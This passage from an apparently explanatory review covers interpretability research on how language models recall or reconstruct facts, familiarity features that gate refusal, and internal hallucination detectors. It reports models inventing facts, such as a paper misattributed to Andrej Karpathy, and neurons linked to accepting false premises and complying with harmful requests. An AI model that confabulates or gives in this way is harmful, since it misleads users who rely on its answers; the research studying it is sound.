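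After sorting the answers, Saynova and colleagues repeated the two standard experiments, one that damages and restores vectors and one that blocks attention. The strong effect of the middle MLP layers at the subject's name, mentioned earlier, appeared clearly only for exact recall. Guesses and generic text both depended most on the late layers at the end of the prompt. No position stood out for heuristic answers.

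They then stopped the end of the prompt from attending to the name, nine layers at a time. This lowered the probability of the answer by up to 80 per cent for recall, 40 per cent for guesses and 7 per cent for generic text, and had almost no effect on heuristic answers. Blocking attention to the other words instead lowered the probability by about 50 per cent for guesses and about 20 per cent for heuristic answers. It affected recall less than earlier work had suggested.

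The result for heuristic answers is easy to explain when the cue is the wording. "Canada" doesn't depend on the name Balo Windhair, and blocking the name made answers of this kind more likely. The result is harder to explain when the cue is the name. If GPT-2 XL gives Japan as the citizenship of the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi, the name must have contributed, yet blocking it lowered the probability of such answers only slightly. Perhaps the information had already reached the words in between, or it got through in layers that the researchers hadn't blocked. Saynova and colleagues say that the small effects need more analysis. Until someone explains them, a small drop is weak evidence that an answer didn't come from the name.

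The classifier described earlier is a small neural network trained on the results of the restoring experiment. Much of its accuracy came from generic text, the easiest category. On the three kinds of factual answer alone, it was right 67 per cent of the time for GPT-2 XL, 73 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 70 per cent for Llama 2 13B. It labelled 52 of GPT-2 XL's 250 recalled answers as heuristic. For Llama 2 13B, the more common mistake was confusing recall with guesswork. These scores may be inflated, because paraphrases of the same fact could have appeared in both the training and the test data.

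### Fame as a rival explanation

PRISM's recalled facts are about fairly popular subjects, its guesses are about obscure ones, and its heuristic answers are about people and things that don't exist. The effect of blocking the name falls in the same order, from 80 per cent to 40 per cent to almost nothing. A model may simply have more information to retrieve for a famous name, whether or not it recalls the fact in question.

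Models process familiar and unfamiliar names very differently. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish language models about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Simple measures of how widely activity spread across a layer, taken before the model began to answer, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. The separation between famous and invented names was therefore not merely due to the invented names being made up.

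The network trained on PRISM used the effects of interventions rather than raw activity, so the comparison is indirect. But a classifier that detected only fame could plausibly do well on the PRISM items. Fame can't explain the difference within PRISM between heuristic answers based on the name and those based on the wording, since the subjects of both are invented. That difference is much smaller than the one between recall and guesswork.

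Confidence is another possible explanation. When Saynova and colleagues repeated the restoring experiment on predictions to which the model gave a low probability, the end of the prompt became more important. They acknowledge that a model may behave differently whenever its predictions have low probability. Ruling out both explanations would require guesses about famous people and recalled facts about obscure ones, matched for probability.

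### Errors about famous and obscure people

Cheang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 questions about someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and first sorted the answers by whether they were correct. They left out relations such as citizenship because a model can often guess those from the name. Llama got 3,506 questions right and 8,787 wrong.

For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q with their average M:

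JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If blocking the name cuts the first answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.53. If blocking the name cuts it from 0.3 to 0.2, the divergence is 0.01.

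Errors with a divergence above the average for correct answers counted as associated hallucinations, and the rest as unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, so only 16 per cent of its errors depended strongly on the subject by this measure. Mistral's figures were similar.

Cheang and colleagues then compared the groups at each of the three steps. At the name, the subject representations had about the same length (norm) for associated errors as for correct answers, but were about 5 per cent shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. Attention also carried much more from the name to the end of the prompt for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors.

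The groups differed most clearly in the model's vectors at the last token of the prompt. In the early layers these vectors were similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 within each group (1 means two vectors point in the same direction). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, as though each subject had moved the vector in a different direction. Among unassociated errors it was still about 0.5, and the vectors seemed to reflect mostly what the prompts had in common, such as a request for somebody's father. The model also spread its probability over many more answers for these errors.

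This fits the sum of votes described earlier. If the name contributes little, the relation mostly determines the outcome, and many names of the right type get similar scores.

Detectors did badly on associated errors. Each detector below had to separate correct answers by Llama from one kind of error, and the figures are AUROCs:

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
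|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Subject representation | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed gave the same pattern, at 0.62 and 0.84. The page views in the last row don't come from the model, yet they detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. Much of what the probes detected may therefore have been the person's fame.

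Popularity did not help detect associated errors because their subjects were about as popular as those of correct answers. Among the least popular subjects, 94 per cent of answers were unassociated errors, 5 per cent were correct and 1 per cent were associated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 34, 52 and 14 per cent. Associated errors thus made up about 1 per cent of errors about the least known people and 29 per cent of errors about the best known. Users probably ask more about well-known people, so the overall figure of 16 per cent may understate how often they meet such errors.

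In the refusal experiment described earlier, Llama also learned to refuse far more of the questions behind unassociated errors than of those behind associated ones. Training on associated errors didn't carry over to unassociated ones either, as Llama then refused just 23.5 per cent of the questions behind them. Cheang and colleagues explain this by the positions of the last-token vectors. The vectors for unassociated errors form a cluster that training can link to refusal, while those for associated errors are scattered among the vectors for correct answers.

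### What the sorting rule builds in

The results on attention are partly circular. An error counts as associated only if blocking the name changes the prediction a lot, so we should expect a lot of information to flow from the name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this but cite independent support from their other interventions, which corrupted the vectors at the name and at the end of the prompt. But corrupting the name's vector also tests how much the prediction depends on the name, so an error selected for one effect will probably show the other. The norms and the similarities between vectors are better evidence, because neither involves removing anything.

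The threshold is also a problem. Suppose five correct answers have divergences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 (again invented). Their average is 0.4, so an error with a divergence of 0.35 counts as unassociated, although it depends on the subject more than three of the five correct answers do. A lower threshold would reclassify some unassociated errors as associated and raise the 16 per cent figure.

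Cheang and colleagues split the errors but not the correct answers, so the correct group may include lucky reconstructions as well as recalled facts. Luck is less of a worry with their questions than in the older set of 1,209 completions, since a model is unlikely to guess a full name or an exact date of birth. Still, it would be useful to apply the same threshold to the correct answers. If those with a low divergence looked like unassociated errors inside the model, this would be good evidence that the internal difference reflects dependence on the subject, whether or not the answer is true.

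It is also unclear how the model produces wrong answers that are associated with the subject. When a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it may have reconstructed the answer from his connection with the city, or it may have accurately recalled a false claim from its training data. Blocking his name would change the prediction in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

### Where the two studies agree

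Sorting the groups by how well known the subject is and whether the answer is true shows what each study compared:

| | Well-known subject | Obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer** | Exact recall (Saynova and colleagues); most correct answers (Cheang and colleagues) | Few cases |
| **False answer** | Most associated hallucinations (Cheang and colleagues) | Many guesses (Saynova and colleagues); most unassociated hallucinations (Cheang and colleagues) |

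The two studies' categories match only roughly. Some of PRISM's guesses are true, and its heuristic answers are left out because claims about invented people are neither true nor false. But both studies compared true answers about well-known subjects with answers about obscure ones, and both found a large internal difference. Only Cheang and colleagues compared true and false answers about well-known subjects, and they found little internal difference. PRISM's results don't contradict this, because its recall group contains only correct answers.

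In one set of questions, Brzezinka found that famous names were easy to tell from others, but that right descriptions of famous athletes were much harder to tell from wrong ones. The names could be distinguished even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, although it described none of the 42 famous athletes fully correctly in all five attempts. The largest model, with 11 billion, did so for 19. The best result for telling right descriptions from wrong ones was an AUROC of 0.93, from a probe on the largest model. Brzezinka calls this result suggestive, and others were inconsistent. With only 42 athletes, a few cases can change the figure substantially. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) cites Cheang and colleagues as agreeing that such signals reflect familiarity, not truth.

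A single pathway could produce all these results. For a known name, the model would retrieve many attributes and move them to the end of the prompt, where either the right one or a strongly associated wrong one could become the answer. For an unknown name, it would retrieve little, so the answer would depend mostly on the relation and the wording. On this reading, Saynova and colleagues found that the subject's contribution varies in strength, and Cheang and colleagues found that a strong contribution can lead to a wrong answer.

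That would favour the single-mechanism account of recall over the one with separate parts, though not decisively. Neither study isolated reconstructions about well-known people or recalled facts about obscure ones, which are the groups that could settle the matter. For well-known people, the best probe still separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.69, clearly above chance. It may have detected a trace of recall, or something else that differs between the groups, such as how common the answer is.

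### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The closest thing to a test on larger models is *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 12 models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-32B. Luo, Peng and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's internal vectors whether the model's answer was true. They then blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's prediction changed.

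If it did, they called the case question-anchored; otherwise they called it answer-anchored, because the probe seemed to rely on the answer itself. Removing the question altogether hardly changed the probe's predictions in answer-anchored cases. The models were right more often in question-anchored cases, which also tended to involve more popular subjects. This split resembles the one Cheang and colleagues found between answers that depend on the subject and answers that don't.

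A further probe distinguished the groups using the original vectors. Across four sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.93 for Llama 3 70B and 0.75 to 0.88 for Llama 3 8B. It was higher for the larger model on every set, so the groups don't seem to get harder to distinguish as model size increases.

However, Luo and colleagues measured changes in the probe's classification after the model had already given its answer. A model could recall an answer from the question even if the probe classified that answer only by how plausible it sounded. The classification is also more likely to flip if the probe's score was close to the cutoff to begin with. So the experiment shows two ways to judge an answer from the model's internal vectors, but we don't yet know whether they correspond to two ways of producing one.

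The researchers also scored how much the probe depended on attention from the question to the answer, and the scores formed two peaks, one of them near zero. This may be evidence against a smooth mixture of recall and reconstruction, which should give a continuous spread, but easy cases could account for part of the lower peak. The score multiplies attention by how much a small change in attention would affect the probe's error. When the probe is right and very confident, that effect is close to zero however much the probe relies on the question.

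### Recall and reasoning

Reconstruction sometimes involves inference, so one might look for it by comparing recall with reasoning. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, using 30 questions of each kind. The recall questions were about facts such as the capital of France. Many of the reasoning questions were linguistic puzzles, in which the model had to work out the rules of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences.

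They identified layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active on one kind of question, then switched them off. Disabling the recall components lowered accuracy by 15 per cent on recall questions and 2 per cent on reasoning questions. Disabling the reasoning components lowered it by 3 per cent on recall questions and 14 per cent on reasoning questions. Disabling the same number of random components changed accuracy by about 2 per cent. Supporting the separable account requires this sort of evidence of selective damage in both directions, which neither Saynova and colleagues nor Cheang and colleagues provide.

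The study is too small to provide strong evidence. If the 15 per cent refers to percentage points, it amounts to four or five questions out of 30. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the paper describes experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers support recall while deeper layers support reasoning, but in their tests the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and those that favoured recall included 17, 19 and 25.

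The bigger difficulty is that solving a puzzle isn't much like reconstructing a missing fact. The prompt contains everything the model needs to solve the puzzles. The same is true of simpler reasoning questions in the set, such as one that says Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Components that matter for such tasks may have no role when a model guesses a birthplace from a name. A closer test would use questions like the one about Oasis and the Boardwalk, where the model must infer the answer from other stored facts. Disabling the recall components would probably harm those answers too, because the inference starts with recalling that Oasis formed in Manchester.

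## Internal signals that a name or question is familiar

Models process famous and obscure names so differently that fame confounds comparisons between recall and guesswork. A model could also use this difference to avoid guessing. If an internal signal marks the made-up name Torvald Ekmark as unknown, the model can decline to give his birthplace instead of answering "Sweden". Researchers have found such familiarity signals in many models. It is less clear whether models rely on them, and whether a signal that a name is familiar means the model has the relevant facts.

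### Splitting a vector into features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for directions instead. They assume that each concept has its own direction in the space of internal vectors, and that any one vector is the sum of a fairly small number of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from examples. It converts an internal vector x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

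x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, and the number in front of it is how active that feature is. The vector b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ × (number of active features)

so the network has to copy x accurately while using few features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Nobody tells the network which concepts to look for. Researchers decide afterwards what a feature stands for, mostly by reading the text that activates it.

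Researchers can also steer a model by adding a feature's direction to an internal vector as the model runs:

new x = x + αd

where α is the strength of the push. If the model then behaves differently, its later layers respond to that direction. They may not respond at the strengths that occur in normal use.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Google's Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had a model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

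They then looked at the last token of each name and gave every feature a separation score:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A hypothetical feature that is active on 80 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.75, the difference between the two rates. For features that mark unknown names, the score is the rate for unknown names minus the rate for known ones. To avoid features that work only for films or only for cities, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9 of 26, about a third of the way up. Meng and colleagues found the strongest effect at the subject's name at roughly the same relative depth in GPT-2 XL.

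The best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The best "known" feature was active on LeBron James and San Francisco. Ferrando and colleagues checked the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, these titles activated the unknown features more often and the known features less often.

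The features came from the base version of Gemma, which only predicts text. Google trained the chat version to decline some questions, and the same features affected how often it refused. Ferrando and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown feature's direction, the model refused nearly all of them in every category, and it also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write in that direction, refusals dropped sharply. Adding the known feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise refused to discuss. Chat training therefore seems to have linked refusal to a distinction the model could already make.

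Steering also changed retrieval. The attention heads that extract attributes normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown feature at a known name reduced their attention to it, and adding the known feature increased it. This could partly explain why Cheang and colleagues found so little information travelling from the name to the end of the prompt in errors that depended little on the subject.

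Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that predict whether an answer will be wrong. They used an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, read its vectors after the whole question but before the answer, and left out refusals. The best feature separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.732, which means it misranked more than a quarter of the pairs made up of one correct and one wrong answer. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Unlike a feature read at the name, it can reflect the rest of the question. The test had to exclude basketball players because the model refused almost every question about them.

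The steering effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are imperfect, since a model can guess some attributes of a name it doesn't know, or know facts they didn't ask about. Guessing could matter a lot for some categories. In another invented example, suppose each city has three attributes and the model has a 30 per cent chance of guessing each one. Of the cities it knows nothing about, it would get at least two attributes right for 22 per cent and none right for 34 per cent. After excluding those with one right answer, 39 per cent of the remaining unfamiliar cities would be labelled "known". A film's director is much harder to guess, so guessing should cause fewer wrong labels for films.

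### The default refusal in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million interpretable features in place of its neurons, then diagrammed which features activated or suppressed others on a given prompt. They tested these diagrams by changing features in the original model. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those successes.

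One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. His name was unfamiliar to the model. When it continued a text about him, it answered pickleball, but as an assistant it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. The tracing showed a group of "can't answer" features behind the apology. Features that are active in any conversation with a user switched this group on, so it is on by default. Features for unfamiliar names added to the effect. These also appeared to be on by default, because the words of the name and a general feature for first names were enough to activate them.

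For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated features that represent known people and known answers, and these suppressed the "can't answer" group. The model then output "Basketball". Jordan's name and the word "sport", which promotes sports in general, each added support for that word. Chughtai and colleagues found the same sort of addition in smaller models.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Contrary to the account, activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity.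 Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The researchers used this mechanism to explain a naturally occurring error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. Several of the known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

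The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name, stopped refusing, and reconstructed a likely paper from his field. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that such features mean the model knows what it knows. It may only be guessing whether it is likely to have an answer, based on who the question is about. People do something similar when a familiar question gives them a feeling of knowing.

### A direction for confabulation

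Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, looked for a single direction that separates made-up answers from answers recalled from memory. They asked the chat version of Llama 3 8B about real and invented things in eight categories, including proteins, airports, celebrities and legal matters. They read the layer 14 vector at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer.

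A classifier trained only on questions about celebrities sorted questions from the other seven categories with 91.5 to 99 per cent accuracy. But one trained only on medical questions got 50 to 58 per cent on the other categories, which is close to chance. Ardoin and colleagues attribute the poor result to their method, which picks out the largest variations in the data whether or not they are related to familiarity.

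They then steered the model with the direction from the celebrity questions. When asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist, the model normally listed headaches, numbness and weakness. When steered away from confabulation, it replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional. Moderate steering also reduced invention in the other categories and mostly left answers about real things unchanged. Only extreme steering made the model deny knowing real people. This is encouraging for reducing invented answers, though refusing to discuss a fictional disorder is easier than noticing that a particular fact about a real one is missing.

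As a control, Ardoin and colleagues trained a classifier on questions that require no facts about the subject, such as the last letter of "Marie Curie", and it did little better than chance on the original questions. They conclude that the direction reflects the model's response to a request for facts, not simply whether the name is familiar. But the medical questions failed to transfer in much the same way, even though they do require facts. The spelling questions may therefore have failed because the method picked up something other than familiarity, while the model still encoded Marie Curie as familiar. A fairer test would be to search all the vectors from the spelling questions for a familiarity signal.

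### Neurons that predict hallucination

Besides familiarity, a general readiness to go along with the user could separate confident inventions from correct answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, argue that some neurons represent this readiness. They trained probes on six models' answers to trivia questions, using a penalty that forces most neurons' weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand kept a nonzero weight. Probes using these neurons identified wrong trivia answers with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for probes using the same number of random neurons.

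The probes were trained on real questions, but several also worked on questions about invented subjects, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Accuracy on these was 97 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, which was lower than the accuracy with random neurons. When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up a correct answer when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The neurons were still predictive in the base models, so chat training probably didn't create them.

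Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work with Google's Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons were enough to detect its wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.81. Switching them off lowered the share of correct answers slightly, from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, although one might expect fewer hallucinations to mean more correct answers. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. The fall could still fit the account of Gao and colleagues if this test counted refusals as wrong, because a less compliant model would lose points for declining to answer. Cavus and colleagues did count refusals as wrong when they labelled answers to find the neurons.

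The nine neurons also aren't unique. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons that the probes chose in Gemma closely matched the activity of neurons they didn't choose. When neurons are this similar, a penalty of this kind tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily, and the probes chose different neurons when given different samples of the same data. The signal is real, but it is spread across many neurons, so a short list doesn't show where hallucination happens.

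### Whether models use the signal

Most of these steering experiments change a model's activations much more than any prompt would. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested at normal strengths the two features that Ferrando and colleagues published. They first confirmed the original result. When they steered with the unknown feature, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer 79 per cent of 400 questions about unknown names, up from 33 per cent.

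They then changed the feature only at the name. Setting it near the 95th percentile of its values on real prompts raised the refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Setting it to the extreme value that steering reaches raised the rate by 12 points. Steering itself raised the rate by 46 points, but it also changed the feature at every token between the name and the end of the prompt.

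Their main test swaps values between matched questions. They took a question about a known name, gave the feature the value it had for an unknown name, and checked how much of the usual difference in refusals appeared:

share carried = (refusals for known names after the swap − refusals before it) / (refusals for unknown names − refusals for known names)

Gemma declined questions about unknown names more often than questions about known names, by 27.7 percentage points. The unknown feature accounted for 12% of this gap, or about three points, and the known feature accounted for 5%. Neither share was clearly different from zero.

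A single feature may capture only part of how a model represents familiarity, so Che and Li also tested the direction between the average vectors for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known name the value of an unknown one covered 0.89 of the gap, but the opposite swap covered only 0.07. This would happen if the model stored the information in several places and a mark of "unknown" in any one of them were enough to trigger a refusal, because clearing one mark would leave the others. In Gemma, the same swaps gave 0.27 and 0.61. The two models therefore seem to depend on familiarity in different ways, and a single feature in one small model is a poor basis for general claims.

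Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, also found a gap between detecting unknown names and acting on them. A probe on Gemma 2 2B separated real places and things from invented ones, such as the country of Norlandia, without error. But amplifying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times didn't make the model refuse more often. That feature was in layer 22 of 26, which may be too late to affect the decision. The angle between a direction for detecting fake names and one for refusing was about 83 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap.

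The angle between the two directions was almost identical before and after chat training, and they infer that the gap dates from pretraining. The inference is weak because they built both directions from the model's output weights for a few hand-picked words. If chat training barely changes those weights, the angle will stay the same whatever happens elsewhere in the model. They also found that the angle doesn't predict how easily one can steer a behaviour.

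Steering still works on newer models. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* tested a familiarity direction in Gemma 4 12B with questions about Polish athletes. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing the other way lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often reduced the output to nonsense, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. But the steering applied to every token as the model wrote, and the paper acknowledges that the results don't show what the model does without steering.

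### Recognising a name without having the fact

A feature at the name can't show whether the model has the fact a question asks for, at least when the name comes first. After reading "The movie 12 Angry Men", a left-to-right model hasn't yet seen whether "was directed by" or "was released in" comes next. The feature has the same value in both cases, though the model may have stored the director and not the year. At best, the feature can summarise how much the model knows about the film. Ferrando and colleagues labelled a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right, even if it got the others wrong, so their labels have the same limitation.

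Che and Li provide direct evidence that the known feature, which signals familiarity, is separate from the information that helps the model answer. They asked Gemma 2 2B the same questions using either a common name or a rare alias, for example the game Battlefield Play4Free and its abbreviation BFP4F. The common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and also made the known feature more active. When they copied the whole vector from the common name into the prompt with the alias, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. When they copied only the known feature's value, accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

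Models also seem to recognize names much more easily than they recall facts about them. The smallest model that Brzezinka tested could pick out famous athletes' names but could not reliably describe the athletes. Even by a standard that forgave omissions, it was right about only 6 of the 42, while the largest model was right about 33. Qwen3 14B is a more extreme case. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, a probe separated real Polish names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86, but the model's answers were mostly correct for only 7 of 240 real people and cities.

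Current commercial models do much better, but the gap remains. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three of them on public figures and invented people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 93 per cent of the public figures, and of those it gave the right age for 97 per cent and the right country of residence for 87 per cent. It also claimed knowledge of about 5 per cent of the invented people, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 14 to 20 per cent. These false claims show that a model can treat a name as familiar even when the person does not exist.

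A model that refuses only when it doesn't recognise the subject will therefore avoid many made-up answers about unfamiliar people like Michael Batkin, but few about well-known people like Andrej Karpathy. Made-up answers about well-known people resemble the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues found mostly among popular subjects.

### Stored facts, frequent names or training to refuse

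A familiarity signal could reflect how many facts the model has stored about a subject, how often the name appeared in its training data, or what its developers trained it to refuse. These are usually correlated, because texts that mention a person tend to include facts about them, and developers who train a model to decline choose questions it can't answer.

Refusal training is the easiest possible source of the signal to rule out. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in a base model. The Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* all carried the signal, yet the largest model of each family never refused in 1,600 answers. Gemma 4 12B refused 52 to 64 per cent of the time for real people but 3 per cent of the time for cities. Refusal training seems to determine how a model responds to familiarity, and how it responds can differ by topic.

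Whether a model refuses to answer depends on the relation being asked about, as well as on whether the model recognises the subject. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about made-up subjects, so any definite answer was invented. It calls a relation linear if one fixed formula, object ≈ W × subject + b, converts subject vectors into answer vectors reasonably well. Models invented answers more often for relations that fit this formula, and refused more often for those that didn't. Such a formula returns something plausible for any name, much like the associative memory described earlier.

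It is harder to tell whether the signal reflects stored facts or how often a name appeared in training. Among real names, the signal in the Polish-trained models rose with Wikipedia page views, with an average correlation of 0.28 to 0.57. The correlation was at most 0.11 in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models. Two of the Polish-trained models started as general ones, and further training on Polish text raised their correlations from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. Exposure to Polish text evidently matters, but that text supplied both more mentions and more facts. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for frequency. When models rate how popular something is, their ratings follow how often it appeared in the training text more closely than its popularity on Wikipedia. But a model might base these ratings on something other than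 the signal that governs refusal.

A name's spelling also contributes to the signal. Brzezinka's measures separated obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models had almost no information about either group. In the later data, a classifier given only the letters of a name separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.79. The probes on the models' vectors scored 0.86 to 0.93, so spelling doesn't explain everything they detected.

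An experiment could separate these explanations by training a small model from scratch on invented people, as Zucchet and colleagues did, and varying mentions independently of facts. Some people would appear only in sentences that say nothing lasting about them, such as that they arrived late or closed a window. The two accounts then predict different signals at the name:

| Training text about the person | If the signal tracks stored facts | If it tracks name frequency |
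|---|---|---|
| 100 mentions, each giving the birthplace | High | Medium |
| 100 mentions, no lasting facts | Low | Medium |
| 1,000 mentions, no lasting facts | Low | High |
| No mentions | Low | Low |

The researchers would need to ask about the birthplaces in new wordings to confirm that the model had stored them. They could then train it to refuse questions about a random half of the names in every row, including people whose birthplaces it has stored. If the signal came from refusal training, it would be absent before this training and differ between the two halves afterwards. Swapping the signal's natural values between names, as Che and Li did, would show whether the signal helps determine if the model answers.

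The same model could also show whether familiarity causes errors like the one about Karpathy. The refusal training would have to use a separate set of names and teach the model to answer when it has learned the fact and decline when it hasn't. The training text gives no university for anyone in the table, so any university the model names for them is made up. If it makes up more universities for people who appear 1,000 times in the training text than for people who never appear, and fewer once researchers lower the familiarity signal to the level of an unseen name, then recognising the name leads it to answer.

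## How well detectors separate recalled from reconstructed answers

A familiarity signal describes a whole subject, but people who rely on a model need to know about a particular answer. Researchers have built dozens of detectors that score individual answers using the model's internal vectors, probabilities or text, and flag those that score too high. Published AUROCs often exceed 0.85, but researchers train and grade nearly all of these detectors on whether answers are correct rather than on whether the model recalled them.

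### What detectors read, and when

The earliest detectors run before the model answers and need only the subject's name. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave models the prompt "This document describes" followed by a name. They averaged the vectors at the name's last token over three layers, about three quarters of the way up the model, and trained a probe to predict what share of questions about the subject the model would get right. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly answered 67 per cent of 12 questions about George Washington. On new subjects, the predictions correlated with the true shares at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. The probe gives only one score per subject, so it can't show which individual answers to trust.

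Once a model has read the whole question, a detector can also check how much the last token attends to the subject. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on these attention weights from every head and layer of Llama 2 to predict whether the answer matched a database or met the conditions in the question. On ten datasets with over 40,000 prompts, the classifier did about as well as the probability the model assigned to its own answer. It could also make predictions partway through the model's computation. In the two smaller models, stopping early saved half the time spent on failed answers for most datasets.

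The signal is stronger in the answer itself. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes at different positions to predict correctness. With Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the probes' AUROC was 0.85 at the answer's last token, 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the end of the reply. The best measure based on the model's output scores reached 0.75. The probe's advantage was smaller for Llama 3 8B, where it scored 0.83 and the output measure 0.79.

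Other detectors compare several answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers and grouped those that implied each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is 0.69. The method needs no labelled examples, though Farquhar and colleagues still used correctness to evaluate it. Its average AUROC was 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for a probe trained on correctness.

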